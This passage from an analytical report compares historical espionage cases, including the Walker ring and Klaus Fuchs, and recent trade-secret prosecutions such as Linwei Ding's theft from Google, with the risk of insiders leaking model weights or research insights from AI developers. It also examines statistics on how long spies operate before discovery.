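Walker knew he would lose his access when he left the Navy, so he looked for another radioman. He had become friends with Jerry Whitworth in 1970 at the Navy's radio school in San Diego, where Walker was chief instructor. In September 1974 he asked Whitworth to join him, and suggested that the buyers might be organised crime or an ally such as Israel. Whitworth, by then a civilian, agreed and rejoined the Navy that autumn to steal its secrets.

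This makes Whitworth close to a placed source, although he did not know who he would be working for. The Navy saw him as an experienced radioman who wanted to come back. Whitworth was already copying material on the island of Diego Garcia in 1975, before Walker retired in July 1976, so the supply of secrets continued without a break.

| Whitworth's post | Period | Deliveries to Walker | Payment |
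|---|---|---|---|
| Diego Garcia communications station | 1975–76 | One, covering a year | $22,000, including $4,000 in advance |
| Aircraft carrier Constellation | June 1976 – July 1978 | Seven | $76,000 |
| Supply ship Niagara Falls | Aug 1978 – Aug 1979 | Four | $124,000, most of it paid in June 1980 |
| Alameda naval air station | Sept 1979 – 1982 | Six | $110,000 |
| Aircraft carrier Enterprise | Oct 1982 – Oct 1983 | One in June 1983, unusable; legible copies in April 1984 | None |

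The dates come from the Ninth Circuit, and the payments add up to the $332,000 in the official estimate. Between April 1976 and September 1982, Whitworth made eighteen deliveries, about one every four and a half months, and Walker passed them on about twice a year. A daily key could therefore be many months old when it reached Moscow, unless Whitworth had copied a list of keys for future days.

Once Walker was free to travel, he offered the KGB more frequent deliveries, but it refused because it preferred slower deliveries and a safer source. At a 1977 meeting in Casablanca, his Soviet contact also objected to Whitworth's recruitment, because each new member could expose the ring.

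Whitworth was a less steady spy than Walker. In late 1980 he was frightened when naval investigators visited Alameda about an unrelated crime. The photographs he delivered in June 1983 were out of focus, which USNI News describes as a deliberate attempt to be paid twice. He had kept copies and photographed them again, so the Soviets received readable versions about ten months late, after he had left the Navy.

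Nobody else in the ring could replace Whitworth. Walker's brother Arthur, an engineer at a defence contractor, supplied two documents about ship repairs and damage. Walker's son Michael copied more than 1,500 documents aboard the carrier Nimitz, but he worked in an administrative office, away from the ciphers. Walker spied for more than seventeen years, but he had access to cipher material, first directly and then through Whitworth, for about sixteen. By the time of the arrests, the ring had been without a serving radioman for nineteen months.

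### How Barbara Walker's report ended the ring

Walker's wife Barbara found a bag of classified documents within a year of his first visit to the embassy. He admitted he was spying and took her along to a drop site, although the KGB had warned him to tell his family nothing. She threatened many times to report him. The operation depended on her silence for about sixteen years, through their divorce.

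Barbara Walker telephoned the FBI in Boston in November 1984. According to The Independent, she was afraid that one of her daughters would be drawn in. John Walker had tried in 1979 to recruit their youngest daughter, Laura, who was then in the Army, and Laura persuaded her mother to call. The agent who interviewed Barbara noted that she was drinking and suspected that she was acting out of spite. He marked the report as needing no follow-up, and the Boston office filed it.

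A supervisor found the report about a month later during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to Norfolk. An agent there opened the case in February 1985. The FBI tapped Walker's telephones and arrested him on 20 May, after he left 127 classified documents at a drop site. Whitworth had written anonymously to the FBI in San Francisco a year earlier, offering information about a spy ring, but he lost his nerve and agents could not trace him.

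The Navy suspected none of this. In a 2001 thesis on the fleet broadcast system, Major Laura Heath found that far too many people had access to the keys, and that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying even in theory (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2009, *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*). Ruder (2025), in *Treasonous Tides*, also links the case to the large number of unproductive background investigations that naval counterintelligence had to carry out. Walker had passed his own checks years before he became a spy.

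The KGB protected Walker well by telling only a handful of its officers about him. Yurchenko, despite his rank, first heard of the case after the arrest. Solomatin said that the KGB shared little of the material with its allies, and only in general terms, for fear of exposing the source. Walker was much safer from defectors and stolen Russian files than Ames and Hanssen, who both had reason to fear them. The KGB at first refused to believe that his former wife had given him away.

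### What Fuchs passed at each stage

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. According to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, he volunteered to spy for the Russians in 1942, while working on the British part of the bomb project, but History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* puts his first delivery in 1941. In his confession, which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that at first he meant only to tell the Russians that the work was going on.

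The work in Britain was mostly theory, including ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, so Fuchs supplied theory. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a January 1944 report to Soviet military intelligence that describes theoretical calculations on fission and on making a uranium bomb.

An agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt in August 1943 then brought British scientists to the United States. Fuchs first joined a research unit in New York, where he met his Soviet contact five times in a few months. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory building the bomb, where he passed on the design of the plutonium weapon. In April 1945 Moscow told its New York office that his information was of great value and asked for more technical details, which it could do only because he was still in place.

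After the war Fuchs stayed at Los Alamos for another year, according to a University of Oxford (2020) lecture. He then moved to Harwell, Britain's new atomic research centre, and became head of theoretical physics. His position was now more senior, but he had left the American laboratory that built the bomb. He kept meeting Soviet officers until he broke off contact in 1949.

Fuchs's access depended on his assignments. He could not have supplied the design of the plutonium bomb from New York, and he got access to it because the project needed a good physicist at Los Alamos. AI developers also move capable researchers onto the next model. Restricting staff to their current project would have slowed Hanssen, but it would have hindered Fuchs much less, because each new job gave him access to new secrets.

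### How decrypted messages exposed Fuchs

During the war, Soviet missions in the United States reported to Moscow in cipher, and the Americans kept copies of their telegrams. The cipher should have been unbreakable, but the Soviets had issued some of its single-use keys twice. According to an NSA chronology of the codebreaking project, later known as Venona, Meredith Gardner translated a few messages in the second half of 1946, including one about the atomic bomb. The FBI began working with him in October 1948. Most messages used cover names, so agents usually had to identify people from details of their jobs and travels, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

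In 1949 this work led investigators to Fuchs. According to Spyscape's *Spycatcher*, the messages suggested only that he might have passed atomic information once in New York, and neither London nor Washington knew that he had been spying for seven years. Using the decrypts in court would have revealed the codebreaking, so MI5, the British security service, needed a confession.

When Fuchs told the authorities at Harwell that his father was taking a post in East Germany, William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, used this as a reason to talk to him. On 21 December 1949 Skardon accused him of spying in New York, which Fuchs denied. He confessed a month later, though according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* he always refused to reveal some parts of his work as a spy. His signed statement left out the science, which he described separately to Michael Perrin, an atomic energy official who could understand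 it.

The evidence against Fuchs was five years old, and he had already stopped supplying secrets when MI5 confronted him. Soviet intelligence had learned about the codebreaking from Kim Philby in 1949, but it could not take back telegrams that the Americans had already copied. A spy at an AI developer could face the same risk, since stored messages and access logs might expose a theft years after the buyer received the models.

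### Cipher keys, bomb designs and AI models

| | Daily cipher key | Bomb design | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A card or part of a page | Notes and drawings | Terabytes for a large model | From a sentence to a large body of code |
| Loses its value | For new messages, after a day | Over decades | Over months | Often over several models |
| Who holds it | Radio staff across the fleet | Scientists, each with a part | Many use them, few need the file | Research staff, in varying amounts |
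| What the buyer also needs | A matching machine and the recorded messages | Nuclear material, factories and physicists | The architecture and computing power | Computing power, data and skilled engineers |

The comparison with Walker is weakest on the size of what is stolen. Boak (1973), in a lecture for the NSA, praised a cipher machine that needed only one three-cent punched card for its daily setting. Walker and Whitworth photographed their material and put the originals back, so an inventory would have found nothing missing. Model weights are far larger than cipher keys, and copying them gives a developer much more to notice. The ring's long run is therefore little evidence of how long a spy could keep copying weights. It is a better guide to how long a spy could keep passing on insights, which can be as small as a key and leave as little trace.

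Fuchs is more like a researcher who leaks insights than Walker is. He understood what he was passing on, could choose what mattered and could answer questions about it. Walker needed none of these abilities, because a buyer could use the key lists he copied without his help.

Cipher keys lose all their value for new messages, and they lose it much faster than models do. If a source at OpenAI made deliveries at Whitworth's average pace, there would be between two and three for each new generation on the narrow count, and two or three new versions between deliveries on the broad count. Even at that rate, a buyer would stay fairly close to the developer if each delivery contained the newest model.

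Each cipher key decrypted only one day's messages, so any key list that Walker's ring failed to copy left a gap that later lists could not fill. A foreign intelligence service that misses one AI model can keep running the old one until it gets the next, so in this respect the AI insider has an easier task than Walker had. Fuchs's material kept its value even longer, because a weapon design from 1945 was just as workable in 1949.

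A spy can find a successor more easily when many people have access. Every ship that received a broadcast needed the key for it, so the Navy had to send its most sensitive material all over the world, and hundreds of people did the kind of work that Walker did. Whitworth held Walker's old job on the Niagara Falls. An AI developer has the same problem with insights that many researchers need to know, but much less of a problem with weights, which few people need to copy out.

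Having fewer people with access did not keep the Soviets out of the bomb project, because Moscow had sources at Los Alamos besides Fuchs, including Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. How long a supply of secrets can last therefore depends partly on how many sources there are in the organisation.

A buyer could use Walker's keys almost at once if it had the cipher machine. Someone who steals a model's weights similarly needs its architecture to use them. The NSA had planned for the loss of the machine and relied on the keys staying secret. A developer whose architecture has leaked likewise relies on its weights staying secret.

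A bomb design took the recipient far more work to use. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after Fuchs handed over the plutonium design, and historians commonly estimate that his information saved it one to two years. It had its own physicists and spent heavily on producing plutonium. A rival AI developer that received algorithmic insights would also have to build something with them, but the delay would probably be much shorter because it may already have the computers, data and experienced staff.

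## Court cases against employees of AI and chip companies

Ames, Hanssen, Walker and Fuchs stole from governments, which later investigated and published some of their findings. When an employee of an AI company steals, the public finds out mainly from criminal charges, trials and lawsuits. An indictment or a company's complaint gives only one side's account. A verdict or a guilty plea is stronger evidence of what happened, although a judge can overturn a verdict.

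The best documented of these cases is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury found that he had stolen the company's trade secrets and had done so to benefit China's government. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out those for stealing to benefit China's government.

### Ding's year of uploads

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in May 2019 as a software engineer on the data centres where it trains its AI models. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the first indictment, he first uploaded confidential material to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and last did so on 2 May 2023. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the end in April 2023. He had worked at Google for three years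 before the first theft that prosecutors know of. Prosecutors said a young Chinese technology company was courting him when the thefts began, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The government counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, taken by a former Google engineer, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. It built its case on 105 of them, which described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. He took knowledge of how to build and run the machines that produce models, which is closer to algorithmic insights than to weights.

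Ding's uploads lasted 346 days. At the pace of OpenAI's releases, that is slightly less than one model generation on the narrow count and six or seven versions on the broad one. Like a long-term source, he kept returning for more information. Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided, pointed out at a hearing in May 2026 that prosecutors could have charged each upload as a separate theft, because Ding took different information each time.

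### His two Chinese start-ups

Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a start-up called Rongshu. He visited it in China late that year and joined its meetings with investors, according to Mint, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about his involvement with either company.

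Zhisuan was meant to help customers train large AI models. A company document from November 2023 mentioned its experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes how Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing that month at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. Late in 2023 he also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, a scheme that pays people with foreign experience to work in China.

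Little seems to have come of Ding's efforts. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding had for months "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The defence later described Zhisuan as defunct. It is still unclear whether the documents helped anyone in China build anything.

### How Google found out

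Google does not seem to have noticed Ding's uploads as he made them. NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* reports that Google became alarmed when he allegedly uploaded more files in December 2023. The Hacker News gives more weight to Google's discovery, late that year, that he had pitched a start-up to investors in China.

Prosecutors alleged that Ding told a Google investigator the December files were a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted them. They also alleged that he downloaded the earlier material from the cloud to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. By their account, Google then learned of the Beijing presentation, reviewed his past network activity and found the year of uploads.

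Google discovered the main theft about a year and a half after it began and seven months after it ended. As with Hanssen's searches of the FBI's case system, the evidence was already in the employer's records. But some records were misleading. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his identity card at a Google building to make it seem that he was at work.

Ding's commercial ambitions did much to expose him, because he needed investors and so had to tell strangers in public what he knew. A recruited source with a handler would not have to do this, and would probably have got through the autumn of 2023 unnoticed. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour but "not quite as blatantly". A state's source would therefore probably last longer in the same job than Ding's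 year and a half, although a defector from the other side could expose such a source, a risk Ding did not face.

### The verdict and the acquittal

The jury heard evidence for eleven days and took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors had charged him with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. For the espionage counts, they also had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled.

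Prosecutors did not have to prove that a government had asked for anything, but their case still failed. Ding argued in 2025 that the theft could not be espionage unless a state had sponsored or coordinated it. Chhabria rejected this argument because the statute contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported at the time.

Ding made the uploads between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence of his links to the Chinese state dated from the following autumn. It included the talent plan application, plans to work with two state-controlled bodies, and a company memo of 14 December about selling services to government agencies and universities. At a hearing in June 2026, covered in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intention during the uploads from what he did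 later. Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could find that he had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022.

Prosecutors also relied on the December 2023 download, which came after the contacts with state bodies. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could be a new theft, and said they had not presented it to the jury as one.

On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Ding had by late 2023 merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling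 the conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The defence argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. "Google chose openness over security," Fondo said. The jury and the judge did not accept this argument, and the theft convictions stood. But such wide access at an AI developer would make it hard to trace a leak, as the FBI found when it could not list who had known about its lost sources.

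### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence wanted three months of home confinement. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for what he now called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500.

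The Justice Department is appealing Ding's espionage acquittal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked companies under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, The Straits Times reports in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, and China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious". The sanctions are a US government decision, so they don't add to what a court has found about Ding's links to the Chinese state.

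### Other engineers accused of taking secrets

Google's security systems did catch another suspected insider in the summer of 2023, a few months after Ding's last upload, and the company cut off her access that August. She then allegedly signed a statement that she had shared nothing, much as Ding did four months later. In February 2026 US prosecutors charged her and two other Silicon Valley engineers, one of them also a former Google employee, with obstruction and stealing trade secrets about phone processors, but not with economic espionage. They alleged that the group moved hundreds of files to outside accounts and that some of the material was later opened in Iran.

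The case closest to a leading AI model is a civil suit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in August 2025 against a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It claimed that he copied confidential files on a single day in July, three days before he resigned, and that it discovered this about two weeks later by reviewing security logs. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, without deciding whether he had stolen anything. He had worked at xAI for about seventeen months, during which it released Grok 2, Grok 3 and Grok 4. An engineer in that position could have passed on three generations of models, but xAI alleged only one instance of copying, just before he left.

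In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the 2-nanometre process of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The prosecutors alleged that a former TSMC engineer who had joined Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-making equipment, repeatedly asked former colleagues for information between late 2023 and early 2025 to help his new employer win orders from TSMC. TSMC noticed unusual activity during routine monitoring and reported it.

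A South Korean case involved a much longer delay. In December 2025, prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker with state investors. A researcher had allegedly copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand around 2016, when he left for CXMT. The first arrests in the wider case came in 2023, the year prosecutors say CXMT began mass production with the technology.

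The table sets these cases beside Ding's and that of Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor.

| Case and status | Length of access | First and last taking | Time to discovery | How it came out | Product generations | Proven state direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google: convicted of theft | 4 years 7 months | May 2022 – spring 2023 | About 18 months | New uploads, investor pitch, then old logs | A year of documents on several systems | None; acquittal under appeal |
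| Phone-processor engineers, Google and others: charged | One lost access in August 2023 | Up to December 2023 | Unclear | Google's security systems | Unclear | None |
| Former xAI engineer: sued | About 17 months | One day, July 2025 | About 2 weeks | Review of security logs | Three during his employment, one taking | None |
| TSMC engineers: charged | Serving staff and a former colleague | Late 2023 – early 2025 | Up to 2 years | Routine monitoring | One, 2-nanometre | None; the buyer was a supplier |
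| Samsung to CXMT: charged | Long-serving staff | Around 2016 | About 7 years | Criminal investigation | One class of memory chip | None; CXMT has state investors |
| Williams, L3Harris: pleaded guilty | Several years | 2022 – 2025 | About 3 years | Company and FBI inquiries | At least eight tools | None; the broker sold to the Russian government |

When employers found out from their own systems, it took them between two weeks and about two years. The seven-year case allegedly involved handwritten notes. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the shortest time comes from a complaint by a company with an interest in showing that its monitoring works.

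The material was mostly meant for businesses. Ding wanted to start a company, while the TSMC material allegedly went to a supplier and the Samsung material to a competitor. Businesses can also use several sources, as Moscow did at Los Alamos. On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets, among other crimes. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) reports that prosecutors had described thefts from several competitors by different means. The jury rejected the broader charge that Huawei operated as a criminal enterprise, and the company says it will appeal.

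Some insiders look for a state buyer themselves. A court sentenced Gong, an American engineer, to nearly four years for stealing a company's trade secrets. While working for a military contractor, he had travelled to China to seek talent programme funding. The US Department of Justice quotes a 2019 email in which he said he "took a risk" by going. In his applications he stressed that his proposed components could be used in radar and missile navigation.

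### Peter Williams, who kept selling

Williams is the closest match to an insider who supplies one model after another, although he worked in a different industry. He was an executive at L3Harris, whose products included software for breaking into phones and computers. He pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets (Arab News, *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities*, 2026).

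Over about three years he sold at least eight components of these tools to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. Like AI models, such tools lose their value, in their case because software companies eventually find and fix the flaws they depend on. The broker wanted more than one delivery, and his contracts provided for further payments for continuing support.

Prosecutors did not show that a Russian intelligence officer directed Williams. A commercial broker did much of what a handler would do, agreeing prices with him and paying him in cryptocurrency. Williams was also senior enough to have wide access without drawing attention, unlike most researchers at an AI developer. His case shows that an insider at a technology company can supply new secrets for three years, at least when each one is a small piece of software.

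### North Korean remote workers

Thousands of North Koreans have taken remote computing jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities. Most do it to earn wages for their government, and some also steal data or money. Among the documented cases in the technology industry, these workers come closest to spies placed on a company's staff.

How long people hired under false identities keep their jobs varies widely. KnowBe4, an American security training company, hired one in 2024. He began loading malicious software almost as soon as his work laptop arrived, and the company cut the machine off within about 25 minutes. In a Maryland case, an American lent his identity to a man in China, who worked on software for the US Federal Aviation Administration from March to July 2023.

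Other jobs lasted longer. According to a 2025 indictment in Georgia, an Atlanta blockchain company hired a North Korean around December 2020, and he allegedly stole cryptocurrency from it about fifteen months later, in March 2022. Another North Korean joined a Serbian company in May 2021 and allegedly stole from it nine months later. The thefts ended both jobs, so either man might have stayed longer if he had only collected his salary.

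Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, helped workers abroad get jobs at more than 300 companies between 2020 and 2023 by keeping their company laptops at her home, so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. In 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Losing one worker did little harm to an operation of that size, because another could apply elsewhere the next day.

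In one case, prosecutors in Massachusetts alleged that between January and April 2024 someone overseas used a remote worker's laptop to reach the files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files included export-controlled technical data. The alleged access lasted about ten weeks, slightly longer than the average gap between OpenAI's numbered releases on the broad count.

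It is hard to judge whether these figures are too high or too low for a source placed at an AI developer. Workers who only want a salary do little that could expose them, so they should last longer than people who steal from the first week. But a video call, a tax form or a laptop in the wrong place can expose a false identity at any time. Ana Montes used her own name and lasted sixteen years. A state that wanted a source on a leading model would probably prefer someone like her, with a real identity and qualifications, to a remote worker using a borrowed identity. The North Korean cases are better evidence about hiring than about how long a source would last, since hundreds of companies failed to notice whom they had employed.

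### State-run sources and successive models

None of these cases shows a source run by a state supplying successive models from an AI developer. The Justice Department described Ding's 2026 conviction as the first ever on AI-related economic espionage charges, but the judge has since overturned the conviction on those charges. Ding's indictment did not allege that an intelligence officer directed him, and xAI's complaint alleged a single theft for a private employer.

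The absence of court cases against employees who passed on one AI model after another would mean more if such spying usually came to light quickly. The race to build large AI models drew public and government attention only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A source who started supplying models in January 2023 and lasted as long as Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow for almost nine years, would be caught in late 2031. The cases that have reached court so far could therefore include spies who were caught quickly but hardly any who would go on for many years.

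The lack of public charges against state-run sources at AI developers is evidence against large numbers of careless spies. Suppose, with invented figures, that each source has a one in five chance of being publicly charged within three years. If five sources had each worked for three years, there is about a 33% chance that none would have been charged. With twenty sources, the chance is about 1%. The lack of charges is therefore compatible with a handful of sources but unlikely with dozens, provided that one in five is roughly right. If the true chance is one in fifty, a lack of charges is likely even with twenty sources.

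The chance that a court case would expose a state's spy may be low. A company may prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly, and a government may hold back charges that would reveal how it learned of the spying, just as Britain avoided using the decrypted telegrams against Fuchs. Even a case that reaches court may not reveal a state's part in it. A source who passed secrets through a private company could be imprisoned for ordinary theft, because proving a state connection takes evidence of communications, payments or a relationship, which the employer's logs rarely contain.

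States may also need insiders less than they did during the Cold War. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has accused China of industrial-scale "distillation", which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without help from anyone inside the company, but it does not supply the weights or the training methods. A state that wanted those would still have a reason to recruit someone with access to them.

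## Data on how long known spies lasted

Ames, Hanssen and the Walker ring are famous partly because they lasted so long, so they are a poor guide to how long most spies last. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department founded in 1986 in response to Walker's spying, keeps a broader database of Americans who spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to compare spies from three periods.

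### PERSEREC's 209 Americans

By 2015 the database covered 209 people. It includes people convicted of spying or a related crime, as well as those who defected, died before trial, or accepted immunity or a lesser charge, as long as there was clear evidence against them. PERSEREC's researchers took their information mainly from press reports, biographies and other published sources. Herbig grouped the 209 by the year they started spying, regardless of when they were arrested.

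| Began spying | Total | Stopped before passing anything | Lasted under a year | Lasted 1 to 4.9 years | Lasted 5 years or more | 5 years or more, as a share of those who passed anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 (9%) | 14 (20%) | 23 (34%) | 25 (37%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 (39%) | 10 (13%) | 16 (22%) | 19 (26%) | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 (28%) | 14 (21%) | 22 (33%) | 12 (18%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |

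Among spies who passed something, the share with long careers was almost identical in the first two periods, at 40% and 42%. Herbig's percentages fall steadily, from 37% to 26% to 18%, a trend Herbig called "heartening" for counterespionage, but they include people who never passed anything. Those cases show how hard it is to start spying rather than how long a working source lasts. They account for the apparent fall in the 1980s, when the authorities stopped 29 people before they had passed anything, compared with 6 in the previous three decades.

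Of the people who passed something, 77% kept going for at least a year in the first period, 78% in the second and 71% in the third. The median duration was between one and five years in all three periods.

### Why so many beginners failed in the 1980s

Herbig attributes the failures to young enlisted servicemen who volunteered in the hope of making some money and were bad at it. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, studied 139 Americans whom the government had charged with spying since the 1940s, and give more of the credit to the authorities. They found that the authorities caught 23% of detected spies on their first attempt at spying between 1945 and 1977, and 38% from 1978 onwards. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a special court to approve wiretaps in spy cases without revealing secrets in public. The court approved an average of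 530 surveillance orders a year between 1980 and 1994, about three times as many as the Attorney General had authorised each year without warrants between 1965 and 1974.

If Taylor and Snow are right, the 1980s figures are evidence that better surveillance shortens spying careers. If Herbig is right, the figures mostly reflect a run of inept volunteers, and a developer could not expect the same success against a capable engineer. Both explanations are probably partly right. Taylor and Snow admit that they cannot measure how much the new law contributed, and their own examples support Herbig. Since 1976 at least 16 people had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets, and FBI agents posing as buyers met every one of them. Another man threw his documents over the embassy wall, but the Soviets thought the package was a bomb and called the fire department. Another offered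 secrets to a stranger in a bar who turned out to be an off-duty policeman.

Watching an embassy catches volunteers who go there, but it is much less likely to catch recruits, because the foreign intelligence service approaches them first. In Herbig's most recent group, 41% were recruits, and family members or friends had recruited about four in ten of those.

### Taylor and Snow's list of durations

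Taylor and Snow's appendix gives a duration for 132 of their 139 spies. It lists 44 as a "single instance" and 43 as lasting five years or more. Those 43 are 31% of everyone on the list, and about half of the 88 people whose spying went beyond one occasion. They lasted about ten and a half years on average, and just over half of them lasted ten years or more.

These durations are rough. Taylor and Snow date the start of Jerry Whitworth's spying to 1971, but according to the appeal court, his first delivery to John Walker came from his 1975–76 posting. They list Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel, at nine years, but he worked for the Israelis for less than two. For some of the atomic spies, they seem to have counted up to the arrest or trial, after the spying had stopped. Errors like these make careers look longer than they were, so 43 is probably too high.

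Taylor and Snow's list includes many of the same people as PERSEREC's, and they acknowledge their debt to the centre's earlier work. Partly because of this overlap, the two lists give fairly similar results, with a large minority, perhaps half, of the spies who got past the first delivery continuing for five years.

### Why the fall after 1990 may be misleading

Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have lasted five years by 2015, and someone who began in 2005 and was still undiscovered ten years later was not in the database at all. Statisticians use the term censoring for gaps like these, which arise when spying is still going on, or still undiscovered, at the time of the count. Censoring hardly affects Herbig's first group, whose members had all begun at least 36 years before she counted them, but it greatly affects the third group.

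An invented example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose ten people start spying every January from 1990 to 2015, and the FBI catches six of them after two years and the other four after ten. A researcher who counts the known cases at the end of 2015 will find 144 two-year spies but only 64 ten-year spies, because the FBI has not yet caught any ten-year spy who started after January 2005. Among the known cases, 31% lasted five years or more, but the true share is 40%. If the longer careers last fifteen years instead of ten, the share among known cases falls to 23%.

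Herbig's share fell from about 40% to 25%. In the example, which assumes ten-year careers, censoring alone would produce a little more than half of that fall. Ten years is close to the average for long careers in Taylor and Snow's list. If careers were longer, censoring alone would produce the whole fall.

The third group also has a different mix of crimes. Herbig classes 78% of its members as classic spies, people who gave a foreign government controlled national security information, compared with 94% and 95% in the earlier groups. The others leaked to the press, broke export rules, stole trade secrets or acted as unregistered agents of a foreign state. A leak to a journalist can be a single act, so a larger share of leakers will shorten the group's average career even if spies for foreign states last as long as before.

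Better detection may also account for some of the fall. Testing this would require giving each group the same amount of time to be caught, for example by counting only people caught within ten years of starting and leaving out anyone who started after 2005. The published table doesn't allow this. Herbig also notes that the numbers are small. If five more of the 48 had lasted five years, the share would be 35% instead of 25%.

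### Manuel Rocha and the spies nobody has found

Herbig wrote that there were undoubtedly more spies whose cases had not become public, and others whom nobody had uncovered. Manuel Rocha was one of them. He joined the State Department in 1981, rose to be ambassador to Bolivia and left in 2002. The FBI arrested him in December 2023, after he boasted of his work for Cuba to an undercover agent posing as a Cuban intelligence officer. He pleaded guilty the next year and received a fifteen-year prison sentence. According to the US government, he had worked for Cuba for about four decades. He was still a respected former ambassador when Herbig published her report, which does not include him.

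He could have supplied secrets from inside the government for only part of those forty years. He had a State Department job for about twenty-one of them and later advised a US military command for several more. Little is publicly known about what he gave Cuba. Even so, his twenty-one years in a trusted post were longer than John Walker's whole career as a spy.

Adding Rocha to Herbig's figures would barely change them, because six years and forty years both fall in her longest category. He would join the 1980s group, raising the share who lasted five years or more from 19 of 45 (42%) to 20 of 46 (43%). A larger number of such spies would make a difference, particularly in the most recent group. If ten people who began after 1990 had each lasted more than five years undetected, the true share there would be 22 of 58 (38%), close to the Cold War level.

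The database picks up some old cases late. It grew from 173 people in PERSEREC's 2008 report to 209 in 2015, and some of those added had begun spying long before. Herbig's example is Marta Velazquez, whom prosecutors accuse of helping Cuba recruit Ana Montes. Even when a spy is listed, the duration may be missing. Larry Wu-tai Chin, a CIA translator, spied for China for roughly thirty years, but Taylor and Snow enter his duration as "NA", so any count of durations made from their appendix leaves out one of the longest spying careers of the Cold War.

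The lists also miss short careers. A person who sold one document in 1995, regretted it and never did it again gave investigators very little to find. The lists therefore include too few very short and very long careers, and nobody knows which gap is larger. The length of the longest careers must be understated, because the lists include only spies who were caught. Taylor and Snow were struck by how many of the spies they studied made foolish mistakes, and worried that a skilled one "might be very difficult to catch".

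### Thefts from companies

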